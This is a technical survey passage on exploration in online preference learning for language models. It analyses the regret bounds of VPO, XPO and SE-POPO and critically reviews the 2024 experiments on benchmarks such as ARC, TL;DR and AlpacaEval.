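When C = 5, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons at a reward gap of 10 and once in 8,100 at a gap of 9, so the win probabilities differ by only 0.00008. Roughly 100,000 comparisons are enough to tell these gaps apart, since the worse answer would then be expected to win about 5 times at a gap of 10 and 12 times at a gap of 9. The proof's approach would suggest about 160 million, because it treats the outcomes as if they were as noisy as coin tosses. The Hellinger distance already accounts for the lower noise of such lopsided comparisons. Bounding it directly, rather than through the difference in probability,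 reduces (3 + e^(2C))² to a multiple of 3 + e^(2C) and lowers the factor in the regret from e^(2C) to e^C.

### The factor e^(C/β)

The other factor comes from the way VPO forms its pairs. Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so the proof has to express the error on a single policy as a difference. It can do this because calibration makes both r_t and r* average zero under π_cal, so the error on π_s equals the average error on the reward gap between an answer from π_s and one from π_cal. But VPO never collects such pairs, because it draws both answers from π_s.

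The proof therefore bounds how much rarer an answer from π_cal can be under π_s. The best policy for a reward between −C and C can give an answer e^(2C/β) times less often than π_ref does. An error on such an answer would be easy to detect in a comparison with π_cal but very hard to detect in the pairs VPO draws. The square root of this ratio, e^(C/β), appears in the regret bound.

The loss occurs even in a small example. A prompt has two answers, A with true reward −1 and B with true reward 1. Let π_ref and π_cal be uniform, C = 1 and β = 0.1. The theorem covers this case with a single feature. B would win 88 percent of comparisons, but suppose A wins the first. The objective is then lowest when A has reward 1 and B has −1, and the best policy for those rewards gives B with probability 2 in a billion. Nearly every later comparison is between A and itself, which gives no information about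 the rewards. On average, about 240 million rounds pass before A and B are compared again, and each round adds 2 to the regret.

Optimism does not help the learner here, because swapping the two rewards leaves J* unchanged. The regret is about 490 million by the time B reappears, and the theorem's bound, ignoring logarithms, is only about five times that. So a better proof cannot remove the exponential dependence on C/β for this sampling rule.

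### What the bound amounts to

The bound on the average regret is e^(2C + C/β)·√(κd/T). With C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^12, or about 163,000. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, but the bound falls below 1 only when T exceeds e^24·κd, or about 26 billion times κd. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| C | β | Highest possible win rate | e^(2C + C/β) | Rounds until the average bound is 1, for κd = 1 |
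|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 73% | 403 | 163,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 20 | 403 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 88% | 163,000 | 26 billion |
| 2 | 0.1 | 98% | 26 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| 5 | 1 | 99.995% | 3.3 million | 11 trillion |

These figures leave out the constants and logarithms. With ten features, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and β = 0.1, the full expression √(N·G·log(m/δ)·T) falls below T only at about 10^15 rounds, compared with 260 billion when those terms are left out.

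A larger β strengthens the guarantee by shrinking the factor, but it also leaves less to learn because the trained model must stay closer to π_ref. With C = 1 and β = 1, no policy that VPO can choose gives an answer more than 7.4 times as often as π_ref does.

C = 1 is also a small value. It means that no answer beats another more than 88 percent of the time, which is implausible for a question with one correct answer. If the correct answer wins 99.9 percent of the time, C must be at least 3.45, and with β = 0.1 the required number of rounds is about 10^36.

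The weight α has the same problem. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem's α is the reciprocal of the average regret it guarantees, so α is small wherever the bound is weak. For C = 1, β = 0.1, ten features and a million rounds, α is about 0.0005. At that weight, the value term can decide only between rewards whose likelihood losses differ by less than about 0.0005, while a single comparison can make the losses of two rewards differ by 2. VPO would then behave almost exactly like maximum likelihood, with optimism as a tie-breaker. The paper's summarization experiments used larger weights, 0.01 and 0.1.

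### What the theorem takes for granted

The learner has to fix α before the first round, using a formula that depends on T, C, β, κ and d. It can choose β and count the features to get d, but C limits the true reward, which is unknown. A tenfold error in α in either direction makes the larger part of the bound about five times worse. Setting C to 1 when 0.5 is enough changes α by a factor of e^6, or 403, and makes the bound about 200 times worse. Mei and colleagues leave adapting α to the data for future work.

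The written proof also covers only a finite set of m rewards, whereas the linear rewards in the theorem form an infinite set. Mei and colleagues refer to a covering argument, which replaces the infinite set with a fine grid. The grid needs so many points that log m is roughly d·log T. With the best α, the regret bound then grows like d√T, not √(dT). The printed α leaves out log(m/δ), which makes the first term of the bound grow like d^(3/2)·√T. With 100 features, each step from √(dT) to d√T to d^(3/2)·√T is a factor of 10. For MEX, Liu and colleagues also prove only the finite case, but they keep the logarithm of the number of hypotheses explicit in both the weight and the bound.

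Every round also relies on minimizing a non-convex objective. The proof requires only that the fitted reward score no worse on this objective than the true reward r*. If the optimizer stops at a reward that scores worse than r* by e, the bound on that round's regret rises by e/α. With α = 0.0005, even an error of 0.001 in a loss summed over all comparisons so far adds 2 to the bound.

Refitting a language model after every comparison would be impractical, so Mei and colleagues also let the learner collect M comparisons per round. The main term of the regret bound then shrinks by a factor of √M, and α grows by the same factor. Averaged per round, this term depends only on the total number of comparisons, so a thousand rounds of a thousand comparisons are as good as a million rounds of one. However, the term 2C√(NT) does not shrink with M. Its average per round is small only when the number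 of rounds is well above d·log T, because a policy explores one average direction per round however many answers it generates. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for training runs with three or four large rounds, which are common for language models.

### Later bounds

Later work improved the dependence on T by using the KL penalty, as in the faster offline rates. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a regret bound that grows logarithmically in T, with a factor of e^(1/β). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) also removes the dependence on a dimension like d, but its factor is (1/β)·e^(2/β), which is about 5 billion for β = 0.1.

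The factor e^(C/β) disappears if one answer in each pair comes from a fixed policy such as π_ref, as in the method of Xie and colleagues. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this can make the flat ends of the logistic curve a bigger problem. Once the current policy is much better than π_ref, its answers win almost every comparison, whether they are excellent or just decent, so the outcomes no longer show how to improve the policy.

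Their algorithm, SE-POPO, draws the second answer from a policy that it replaces at intervals with a better one. Its bonus is the probability, under r, that the best policy's answer beats the second answer, rather than the optimal value J*(r). This keeps the analysis in terms of win probabilities, where the sigmoid's flat ends cause no problem. A lemma then converts win probabilities back into rewards, which increases the bound by a factor proportional to the reward range R. The lemma requires the answer's reward to be at most 1 above its opponent's. The first opponents are too weak to meet this condition, but each interval yields a policy that is better by a constant amount, so about R intervals are enough.

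SE-POPO therefore needs on the order of d·R⁷·log(m/δ)/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε in expected reward, again up to logarithms. For the question whose correct answer wins 99.9 percent of the time, R is 6.9 and R⁷ is about 750,000, compared with the factor of 10^36 above. The two results are not fully comparable, because SE-POPO's theorem measures expected reward without the KL penalty and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. Its d also counts features in which the win probability itself is linear, and passing a linear reward through the logistic curve generally does not produce a win probability that is linear in those features. An appendix extends the result to other classes, with a more general measure of complexity in place of d.

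## The online guarantee for general policy classes

VPO's online theorem covers only linear rewards, and its bound grows exponentially with 1/β. Xie and colleagues prove an online guarantee that covers general policy classes and avoids this exponential growth. Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds the optimistic value term to online DPO and draws one answer of each pair from π_ref. They first show how long online DPO can fail without such changes.

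### How long online DPO can fail

Online DPO works like online VPO without the value term. Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues shows that for every β below (log 2)/8, about 0.087, there is a problem with only two answers where online DPO can do poorly for a long time. With constant probability, it stays at least 1/8 below the best regularized value for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

In this problem, answer a has reward 1 and answer b has reward 1/2. The reference policy π_ref gives a with probability e^(−1/(8β)), and the learner can choose only between π_ref and the optimal policy π*. With β = 0.01, π_ref gives a once in 268,000 answers, while π* gives it practically always. The KL divergence of π* from π_ref is 12.5, so the KL penalty is 0.125 and the value of π* is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for π_ref.

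As long as both answers in every pair are b, the DPO loss is log 2 per pair for either policy. In the proof, the learner chooses π_ref when the two tie. Gradient descent that starts at π_ref would also stay there, because a pair of identical answers has a gradient of zero. The learner can leave π_ref only after it draws a. With β = 0.01, there is a 37 percent chance that it hasn't drawn a after 134,000 rounds.

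| β | How often π_ref gives a | Rounds in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The proposition does not cover β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. But the optimal policy depends on the ratio of the rewards to β, so the same failure occurs at β = 0.1 if the rewards are 10 and 5. Offline DPO also fails, because comparisons of b with itself provide no training signal.

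### One answer from the policy and one from the reference

In round t, XPO draws a prompt x_t, an answer from the current policy π_t and an answer y′_t from π_ref. After someone has compared the two, the next policy is the member of the policy class Π that minimizes

λ·Σ log π(y′_i|x_i) + DPO loss.

The sum runs over all the reference answers so far, and the DPO loss covers all the comparisons. Because λ > 0, minimizing the sum lowers the probability of answers that π_ref gave. At the end, XPO returns the policy with the highest regularized value among those it produced, which one can estimate on validation data.

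The sum is the optimistic value term with π_cal = π_ref. After t rounds, it is roughly t times the average of log π over reference answers. That average equals −J*(r)/β up to a constant, so XPO minimizes ℓ(r,D) − α·J*(r) with α = λt/β. Although α grows linearly with t, λ is proportional to 1/√T in the theorem below, so α is of order √T by the last round, as in MEX.

In the two-answer problem with β = 0.01, the first pair almost certainly consists of b twice. π_ref and π* then have the same DPO loss, but log π(b) is almost 0 for π_ref and −37.5 for π*. Any positive λ therefore makes XPO choose π*, so the second round compares a with b. Answer a wins 62 percent of the time. If a loses, the DPO loss is 0.28 lower for π_ref, and XPO may go back to π_ref. But each reference answer moves the objective by 37.5λ in favour of π*, so with λ = 0.0001 the learner tries a again after about 75 rounds.

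Drawing the second answer from π_ref solves a different problem. In the previous section's example, a lucky first win for the worse answer A kept VPO from comparing it with B again for about 240 million rounds. With a uniform π_ref, half of all pairs compare A with B, whatever the current policy is. B wins 88 percent of these, so it needs about five rounds on average to have more wins than A. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both answers from the current policy can prevent exploration at small β even if π_ref covers the good answers well.

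The pairing also removes the factor e^(C/β) from the proof, because XPO collects the pairs of policy and reference answers that VPO's proof needs but VPO never draws. To see how well earlier rounds cover round t, the proof compares the probability of a pair (y,y′) in that round with its average probability before:

π_t(y)·π_ref(y′) / average of π_i(y)·π_ref(y′) = π_t(y) / average of π_i(y).

The reference answer's probability cancels. Any other fixed policy would work equally well as the source of the second answer.

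### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the total reward of every answer lies between 0 and R and that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. It makes two assumptions about the policy class Π:

- Π contains π*, the policy that is optimal for the true reward at the chosen β.
- For some number S, every policy in Π satisfies |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| ≤ S/β for every prompt and answer.

For policies that are optimal for rewards in the same range, S is at most about R.

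The theorem also uses a measure called coverability,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

where μ is any distribution of answers to each prompt. Coverage, as defined in the background section, rates the data a learner has. Coverability rates the best data that anyone could have for this class, and the learner doesn't need to know the μ that achieves it.

For a single prompt, the best μ gives each answer a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it, and C_cov is the sum of these highest probabilities. In the two-answer problem, π* almost always gives answer a and π_ref almost always gives answer b, so C_cov is about 2. If μ had to be π_ref, the largest ratio would be 268,000. For a lock with 1,000 codes and one policy for each code, C_cov is 1,000.

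Theorem 3.1 sets

λ = c·β/((S + R)·e^(2R)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ)/(T·C_cov) ),

where c is a constant and |Π| is the number of policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy π̂ satisfies

J*(r*) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ constant × (S + R)·e^(2R)·√( C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T ).

As in VPO's theorem, the error falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound includes the factor e^(2R), which is exponential in the reward range, but has no explicit factor exponential in 1/β.

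A more general version replaces C_cov·log T with an exploration coefficient. Let e_t(y,y′) be the error that π_t's implicit reward makes on the gap between two answers. The sequential extrapolation coefficient is the largest value, over all sequences of T policies in Π, of

Σ_t ( E_{π_t,ref}[e_t] )² / max( S², Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i,ref}[e_t²] ).

A term in this sum is large if a policy's implicit reward is inaccurate on the policy's own answers but accurate on the pairs from earlier rounds. The coefficient has the same role as the generalized eluder coefficient in MEX. It is at most a constant times C_cov·log T, and for rewards linear in d features it is about d, whatever β is.

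In the linear case, XPO's bound is therefore of order R·e^(2R)·d/√T, up to logarithms. For rewards between −1 and 1, R is 2 and the factor (S + R)·e^(2R) is about 218. VPO's corresponding factor is 163,000 at β = 0.1 and 20 at β = 1, and XPO's is smaller only when β is below about 0.3.

In the two-answer problem, R = 1, S = 0.375 and Π has two members. With δ = 0.05 and the unspecified constant set to 1, XPO's bound falls below 1/8 after about 100 million rounds for any β. Online DPO can fail for 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01, which is far fewer, so the two results don't prove that XPO is better there. They do prove it at β = 0.005, where online DPO can fail for 36 billion rounds.

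### The value function inside the policy

The proof works token by token. Any policy π corresponds to a function f(s,a), which predicts the regularized reward still to come if the model adds token a to the text s. The value of s under these predictions is

V_f(s) = β·log Σ_a π_ref(a|s)·e^(f(s,a)/β),

and the policy gives token a with probability π_ref(a|s)·e^((f(s,a) − V_f(s))/β).

The prediction f(s,a) should equal the reward for the token plus the value of the text that results from adding it. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman error. Adding up the log-ratios over a whole answer to prompt x gives

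β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = total reward − V_f(x) + sum of the Bellman errors.

For the optimal policy, the Bellman errors are zero, which gives the identity from the derivation section. For other policies, the DPO loss compares the left-hand side for two answers to the same prompt, so V_f(x) cancels. If the sums of Bellman errors differ between the answers, the policy predicts the wrong win probability. DPO therefore fits a value function without representing it separately.

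Because each token determines the next state, XPO doesn't need the second optimization that MEX needs for action values. Xie and colleagues believe that random transitions would make the DPO loss unsuitable without further changes.

Let r_π = β log(π/π_ref) be the implicit reward of a policy π. The identity leads to

J*(r*) − J(r*,π) = β·E_ref[log π − log π*] + E_{π,ref}[ (r_π(y) − r*(y)) − (r_π(y′) − r*(y′)) ],

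with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref. These are the shortfall and the overrating from the previous section, written in terms of policies. Because π* is in Π, each policy that XPO chooses scores at least as well as π* on the objective. This limits a combination of the shortfall and the squared errors on earlier pairs.

The remaining step uses coverability to relate the reward error on current pairs to the error on earlier pairs. For each answer y, the proof sums the probabilities that the policies so far have given it. Until this total reaches C_cov·μ(y), the proof treats the answer as new, without any assumption about its reward. The probabilities of drawing a new answer sum to at most 2·C_cov over all rounds. Once the total reaches this threshold, the earlier pairs contain y often enough to limit the error, and the remaining contributions sum to order C_cov·log T.

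Putting the parts together, the average shortfall in value per round is at most, apart from constants,

(λ/β)·(S + R)²·e^(4R)·C_cov·log T + (β/λ)·log(|Π|T/δ)·log T/T + S·√(log(|Π|T/δ)/T).

The first part grows with the optimism weight while the second shrinks, and the theorem's λ balances them. The third part arises because XPO estimates the value term from a sample of reference answers. The limit S is needed here because a few extreme log-ratios could otherwise dominate the estimate.

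### What a general class still assumes

"General" means that Π can contain policies of any form, including neural networks, but the theorem gives no bound unless Π contains π* exactly. The bound also grows with the size of the class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|Π| is about 11 billion. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would fall below 1 only after more than 11 billion comparisons. Xie and colleagues say that standard arguments extend the theorem to infinite classes. Such arguments count only policies that differ noticeably, which can give a much smaller number.

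Coverability can reintroduce the exponential dependence on 1/β. Suppose Π contains every policy that satisfies the second assumption, and every answer has a very low probability under π_ref, as is the case for long texts. Then for each answer, some policy in Π raises its probability by the full factor e^(S/β). Summing these maximum probabilities over all answers gives C_cov ≈ e^(S/β), which is about 22,000 for S = 1 and β = 0.1, and about 10^43 for S = 1 and β = 0.01.

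XPO therefore avoids the exponential only if the class has more structure, for instance if a policy cannot raise the probability of one answer without raising that of many similar ones. Xie and colleagues expect C_cov to be much smaller than e^(S/β) when π_ref covers the good answers poorly, and note that it can be small when the policies are strongly correlated or spread their probability widely. They do not estimate C_cov for a real language model.

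XPO's theorem, like VPO's, assumes exact minimization of a non-convex objective in every round. Xie and colleagues expect this minimization to become harder as β approaches zero, and note that the objective becomes convex once β is about as large as R. But when β is at least R, the optimal policy gives no answer more than e ≈ 2.7 times as often as π_ref does, so there is little to explore.

### The factor for the reward range

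The factor e^(2R) comes from a lemma that converts errors in win probability into errors in reward. The lemma uses the slope of the logistic curve at a reward gap of 2R, although the true gap is never more than R. Using the slope at R + 1 would give a factor of order e^R. Bounding the Hellinger distance directly, as the previous section does to improve VPO's proof, would lower the factor to order e^(R/2).

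For a question whose correct answer wins 99.9 percent of the time, R is about 6.9, and these three factors are about a million, a thousand and 32. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the factor, so the improvement is large, but the dependence on R is still exponential. Xie and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

Chen and colleagues, who designed SE-POPO, disagree and blame weak opponents such as π_ref, as the previous section explained. Suppose two answers have rewards 6 and 7 points above a typical reference answer. The reference answer then beats the first once in 404 comparisons and the second once in 1,098. Finding the better one by comparing each with the reference answer takes about 600 times as many comparisons as comparing the two directly.

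SE-POPO keeps the same opponent for T rounds before replacing it. Chen and colleagues add up how far each policy's win rate against this opponent falls short of the best policy's, and bound the total over T rounds by a constant times

√( d·T·log(T/d)·log(m/δ) ) + β·T·KL(π_best ‖ π_ref),

where m is the number of candidate rewards and π_best maximizes expected reward without the KL penalty.

The lemma that converts these win rates back into rewards covers any answer y whose reward is at most 1 above that of its opponent y′. If y_best is the best answer, then

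r*(y_best) − r*(y) ≤ 20R·[ P(y_best beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

An answer at most 1 point ahead wins no more than 73 percent of the time, so a much better answer has a noticeably higher win rate.

Besides linear win probabilities, the theorem assumes exact optimization and a reward class that contains the true reward. It also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so for a million rounds β must be below about 0.001, a range where the XPO paper predicts that optimistic objectives will be hardest to minimize.

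SE-POPO's bonus, a win probability, is costly as well, because it averages over answers from the policy in training. Each gradient step would need new samples from that policy, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow, and reweighting old samples worked very poorly. They instead train with the bonus

average over opponent answers y′ of σ( −β log(π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)) ).

The simplification provably changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so the regret bound keeps its form. Like XPO's extra term, the simplified bonus lowers the probability of the second sampler's answers. But this bonus always lies between 0 and 1, so the learner can't keep gaining by driving one answer's probability towards zero.

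Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent alone, using online DPO without a bonus. After the third round of training, the model's answers beat the initial model's 91.2 percent of the time when both answers in each training pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4 percent when one came from π_ref. After the second round, the figures were 87.0 and 86.8 percent. The third-round average reward in the same table is higher for the π_ref pairs, which contradicts the accompanying text, so those two entries are probably swapped. The win rates differ in the direction the theory predicts, but only slightly.

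*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later line of research that takes the same approach, avoiding the exponential by minimizing regret in win probability instead of reward.

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing a random hypothesis from those the data make plausible and acting on it, instead of searching for the most optimistic one. The analysis limits the reward of each step to between 0 and 1 and defines constants for how hard it is to estimate rewards from comparisons, but it doesn't treat the reward range as a separate factor. With a logistic curve, the flat ends would enter the analysis through such constants, since an answer with many steps can still have a large total reward.

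## What the 2024 experiments showed

The guarantees assume exact minimizers and linear or otherwise restricted classes, so they can't settle whether the value term helps a real language model. The 2024 papers tested it on language models of that time with at most 13 billion parameters, mostly against DPO. Anyone who trains with the loss has to decide which answers to use for the extra log-probability term, which is the role of π_cal. The choices differed:

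| Experiment | Starting model | Sign | Answers used for the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO, science questions | Llama-2-Chat 7B and 13B, Flan-T5-XL | Pessimism | Correct answers |
| RPO, chat | Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, both after fine-tuning | Pessimism | Preferred answers in the dataset |
| VPO, summarization | PaLM 2 XXS | Optimism | Losing answers from the policy |
| VPO, chat | Zephyr-7B-SFT | Optimism | Losing answers from the policy |
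| SELM, chat | Zephyr-7B-SFT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Optimism | Answers from the previous round's model |

In VPO's language-model experiments, the pessimistic runs raise the probability of good answers, and the optimistic runs lower the probability of bad ones. DPO already does both, so each version of VPO strengthens one half of the DPO update. A gain over DPO could therefore come from this stronger update and have little to do with uncertainty.

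Using losing answers as π_cal also violates the online theorem's requirement that π_cal not depend on the algorithm, but it may still help exploration. In the three-answer example, b lost three comparisons, a lost one, and nobody tested c. The value term has no effect at the start of training if π_cal is uniform, but it raises c's reward from the first step if π_cal consists of the losing answers, because c never lost.

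### Bandits with known rewards

Mei and colleagues first tested both signs of the value term on two artificial problems where they could compute the regret exactly. One had a single prompt and 10 answers, with true rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The other had varying prompts, 50 answers and a reward linear in 10 features. In both, they set π_cal equal to π_ref, as the theory allows, and used the same procedure without the value term as the baseline. The online learner collected five comparisons per round and then took 20 gradient steps, so it only approximated the minimizer that the theorem assumes.

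Averaged over 50 runs, online VPO with a well-chosen α had slightly higher regret than maximum likelihood for roughly the first 100 rounds and lower regret after that. A learner that explores should show this pattern, since it accepts higher regret early to gather information it uses later. Offline, both methods improved with more data, and VPO had the smaller suboptimality gap throughout.

These experiments isolate the value term better than any of the language-model runs, but exploration is easy in them. In the 10-answer problem, β is 1 and π_ref gives every answer a reasonable probability. Even the optimal policy gives each answer at least 1.5 percent of the time, so a learner with a near-optimal policy, drawing ten answers per round, would draw the rarest one about every seven rounds. The long failures in the earlier sections arise when β is small and a policy almost stops giving a particular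 answer. Mei and colleagues chose their values of β, 1 and in one case 5, to make the differences between methods easier to see.

### Pessimism on a fixed dataset

Mei and colleagues ran the offline test on language models with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had to reply with a single letter. They made three comparisons from each training question by pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. They trained three models for 3,000 steps with VPO, DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model. Every 500 steps, they measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions.

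VPO was more accurate than both baselines on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell sharply after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held up. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to pessimism.

A simpler explanation is that the extra term, with the correct answers as π_cal, is ordinary supervised training on the answer key. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the correct answer with weight β/2 per comparison. The extra term adds αβ if the code averages both losses in the same way, which is twice as much at the reported α = 1. DPO's weight then shrinks as the model learns to separate the pairs, while the extra term's weight stays constant. The experiment did not include a model trained only on the correct answers, which would have shown how much the comparisons contributed.

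The comparisons are also noise-free, since the correct answer always wins. DPO can therefore keep reducing its loss by lowering the probability of the wrong letters faster than that of the right one, which can shift probability to text that isn't one of the options. An SFT loss on the right letter prevents this, so the result shows that the SFT loss stabilizes DPO on this task. It doesn't show how well pessimism works when the quality of answers is uncertain.

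Liu and colleagues tested RPO on chat data, where the preferred answer is only the better of two. They followed the training recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The first recipe uses about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with AI-generated preferences, and the second uses a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They added RPO's SFT loss on preferred answers and kept the other settings unchanged. Apart from the convexity condition, this experiment follows its theory more closely than the other language-model experiments do.

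The experiments used two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and measures how often GPT-4, acting as judge, picks the model's answer over one written by GPT-4. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | MT-Bench |
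|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, starting model | 7.19 | 4.69 | 5.09 |
| with DPO | 21.15 | 17.27 | 7.28 |
| with RPO | 23.28 | 21.01 | 7.38 |
| Released Zephyr-7b-beta | 13.20 | 10.99 | 7.20 |
| Gemma 7B, starting model | 8.35 | 4.61 | 7.27 |
| with DPO | 15.36 | 13.69 | 7.69 |
| with RPO | 15.51 | 13.85 | 7.92 |
| Released Zephyr-7b-gemma | 14.78 | 12.14 | 7.72 |

RPO scores slightly higher than DPO on every measure. Its lead in length-controlled win rate is 2.1 points for Mistral and 0.15 for Gemma. If each prompt counted as an independent win or loss, a 22 percent win rate over 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two models would have one of about 2 points. Both models answer the same prompts, which reduces the error of the difference somewhat. The retrained DPO model scores 8 points above the released Zephyr-7b-beta, which its makers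 also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. This gap is larger than RPO's lead and has nothing to do with the SFT loss, so details of the training set-up can matter more than adding that loss.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the models directly on held-out prompts from the training distribution. They discarded unusable verdicts, which left 150 examples per series. RPO won 56 percent against DPO for Mistral and 54 percent for Gemma. The standard error at that sample size is about 4 points, so neither result clearly differs from 50 percent. The training settings list a single random seed, 42, so the tables don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

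The evidence for the mechanism is clearer. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell steadily during DPO training but stayed notably higher with RPO. The SFT loss is designed to have this effect. The result doesn't show less overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, because the experiment didn't track a gold reward during training.

RPO used a weight of 0.005, written η for an averaged loss. Liu and colleagues chose it by performance on test-split prompts separate from the 150 examples. In the published formula the SFT loss has weight ηβ, so at the start of training it adds only 1 percent to DPO's push on the preferred answer. Its share grows during training, and once the model assigns a pair's recorded outcome a probability of 99 percent, the SFT push is half as strong as DPO's. RPO and the ARC experiment use the same loss in very different proportions, with an η of 0.005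 against an α of 1.

Liu and colleagues also tested Gemma models, averaging the SFT loss over the tokens of each answer and weighting it by 0.2. They report results equal to or better than DPO's on grade-school mathematics, science questions and short Python programs.

### Optimism in online summarization

Mei and colleagues tested online VPO on TL;DR, a task of summarizing Reddit posts. The policy was PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google model, and a larger one, PaLM 2 XS, compared its summaries during training. The baseline, online DPO, used the same procedure without VPO's extra term. VPO kept past comparisons in a buffer and computed this term on the losing summaries in the buffer. Mei and colleagues tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, dividing each by √(1 + number of training steps).

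VPO and online DPO both beat the starting model more often as training progressed over 5,000 steps. VPO's win rate fluctuated more, especially with the larger α, but ended higher. In direct comparisons at step 5,000, VPO beat online DPO, and the larger α did better than the smaller one. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the optimistic term first delays learning by making the data more diverse and later helps by improving coverage, but they don't measure the diversity of the summaries.

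The shrinking weight makes this account harder to assess. With α = 0.1, the extra push on a losing answer starts at a fifth of DPO's push on a pair the policy hasn't yet learned. By step 1,000, the first measurement after the start, α has dropped to 0.003 and that fraction to 0.6 percent. Either the early steps had a lasting effect on what the policy learned, or part of the difference is variation between runs. Repeated runs could distinguish these explanations, but Mei and colleagues describe none for this task.

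PaLM 2 XS was also the judge in the evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score well. The win rates therefore can't reveal overoptimization against this judge.

### Self-exploring language models

SELM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains in three large rounds. They split UltraFeedback's 61,000 comparisons into portions and use a new one in each round:

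1. The current model writes one new answer to every prompt in the portion.
2. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, ranks this answer together with the two from the dataset. The best and the worst of the three form the training pair.
3. Training minimizes the DPO loss plus α times the average log-probability of the new answers. The result becomes π_ref for the next round.

The new answer enters the training pair only if it ranks first or last. If it ranks first, the DPO term in the loss raises its probability, while the optimistic term lowers it.

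The theorem covers a version that collects one comparison at a time, between an answer from the current policy and one from π_ref, and fits all comparisons so far. The practical version runs for only three rounds, fits only the newest portion of the comparisons, and uses many answers from other models.

This is still the best controlled of the online experiments. Zhang and colleagues built an iterative DPO baseline with the same steps, searched for its best batch size, learning rate, number of rounds and rule for updating the pairs, and then used those settings for SELM. They tuned only α for SELM, trying four values between 0.0001 and 0.005 and keeping the one with the highest average score from an external reward model on held-out prompts. This α multiplies the log-probability directly, so it corresponds to αβ in the earlier formulas.

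On AlpacaEval 2.0, SELM raised the length-controlled win rate of Zephyr-7B-SFT by 16.24 points and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 11.75. Iterative DPO alone accounts for most of this, with gains of 14.18 and 10.25 points. The optimistic term is responsible for at most the remaining 2.1 and 1.5 points. These are the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 22.92:

| Round | DPO | SELM |
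|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.89 | 31.09 |
| 2 | 33.91 | 33.53 |
| 3 | 33.17 | 34.67 |

The Llama result is particularly hard to attribute to optimism because the chosen α was 0.0001, and Zhang and colleagues report that on Zephyr this value gives behaviour very similar to plain DPO. They average the benchmark scores over three runs but don't report the spread.

In direct comparisons, SELM beat iterative DPO after the same number of rounds, and on Zephyr it also beat a DPO model trained on twice the data. On six academic benchmarks, SELM's average after the third round was higher than DPO's by 0.5 points for Zephyr and 0.2 for Llama. Some abilities declined under both methods. For example, Zephyr's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 47.2 before the three rounds to 43.8 with SELM and 43.2 with DPO.

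Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of exploration. After the second round, a larger α raised PairRM's scores for the model's answers. They generated these answers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so the scores measure the quality of one answer per prompt, not how many different answers the model tries. In another test, answers sampled from SELM had higher implicit rewards than those sampled from DPO. If each model scored its own answers, the average implicit reward is β times the KL divergence from π_ref, so a higher value would mean only that SELM had moved further from its reference.

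### VPO on the same chat data

Mei and colleagues repeated this experiment with VPO on Zephyr-7B-SFT. They reused the hyperparameters and DPO results from the SELM paper, so the same DPO runs are the baseline for both methods. All the runs start from a model that has already had one round of DPO and has a length-controlled win rate of 15.41 percent.

| Round | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: VPO | AlpacaEval: SELM | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: VPO | MT-Bench: SELM |
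|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 20.52 | 7.53 | 7.50 | 7.53 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 | 7.61 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 24.25 | 7.46 | 7.61 | 7.61 |

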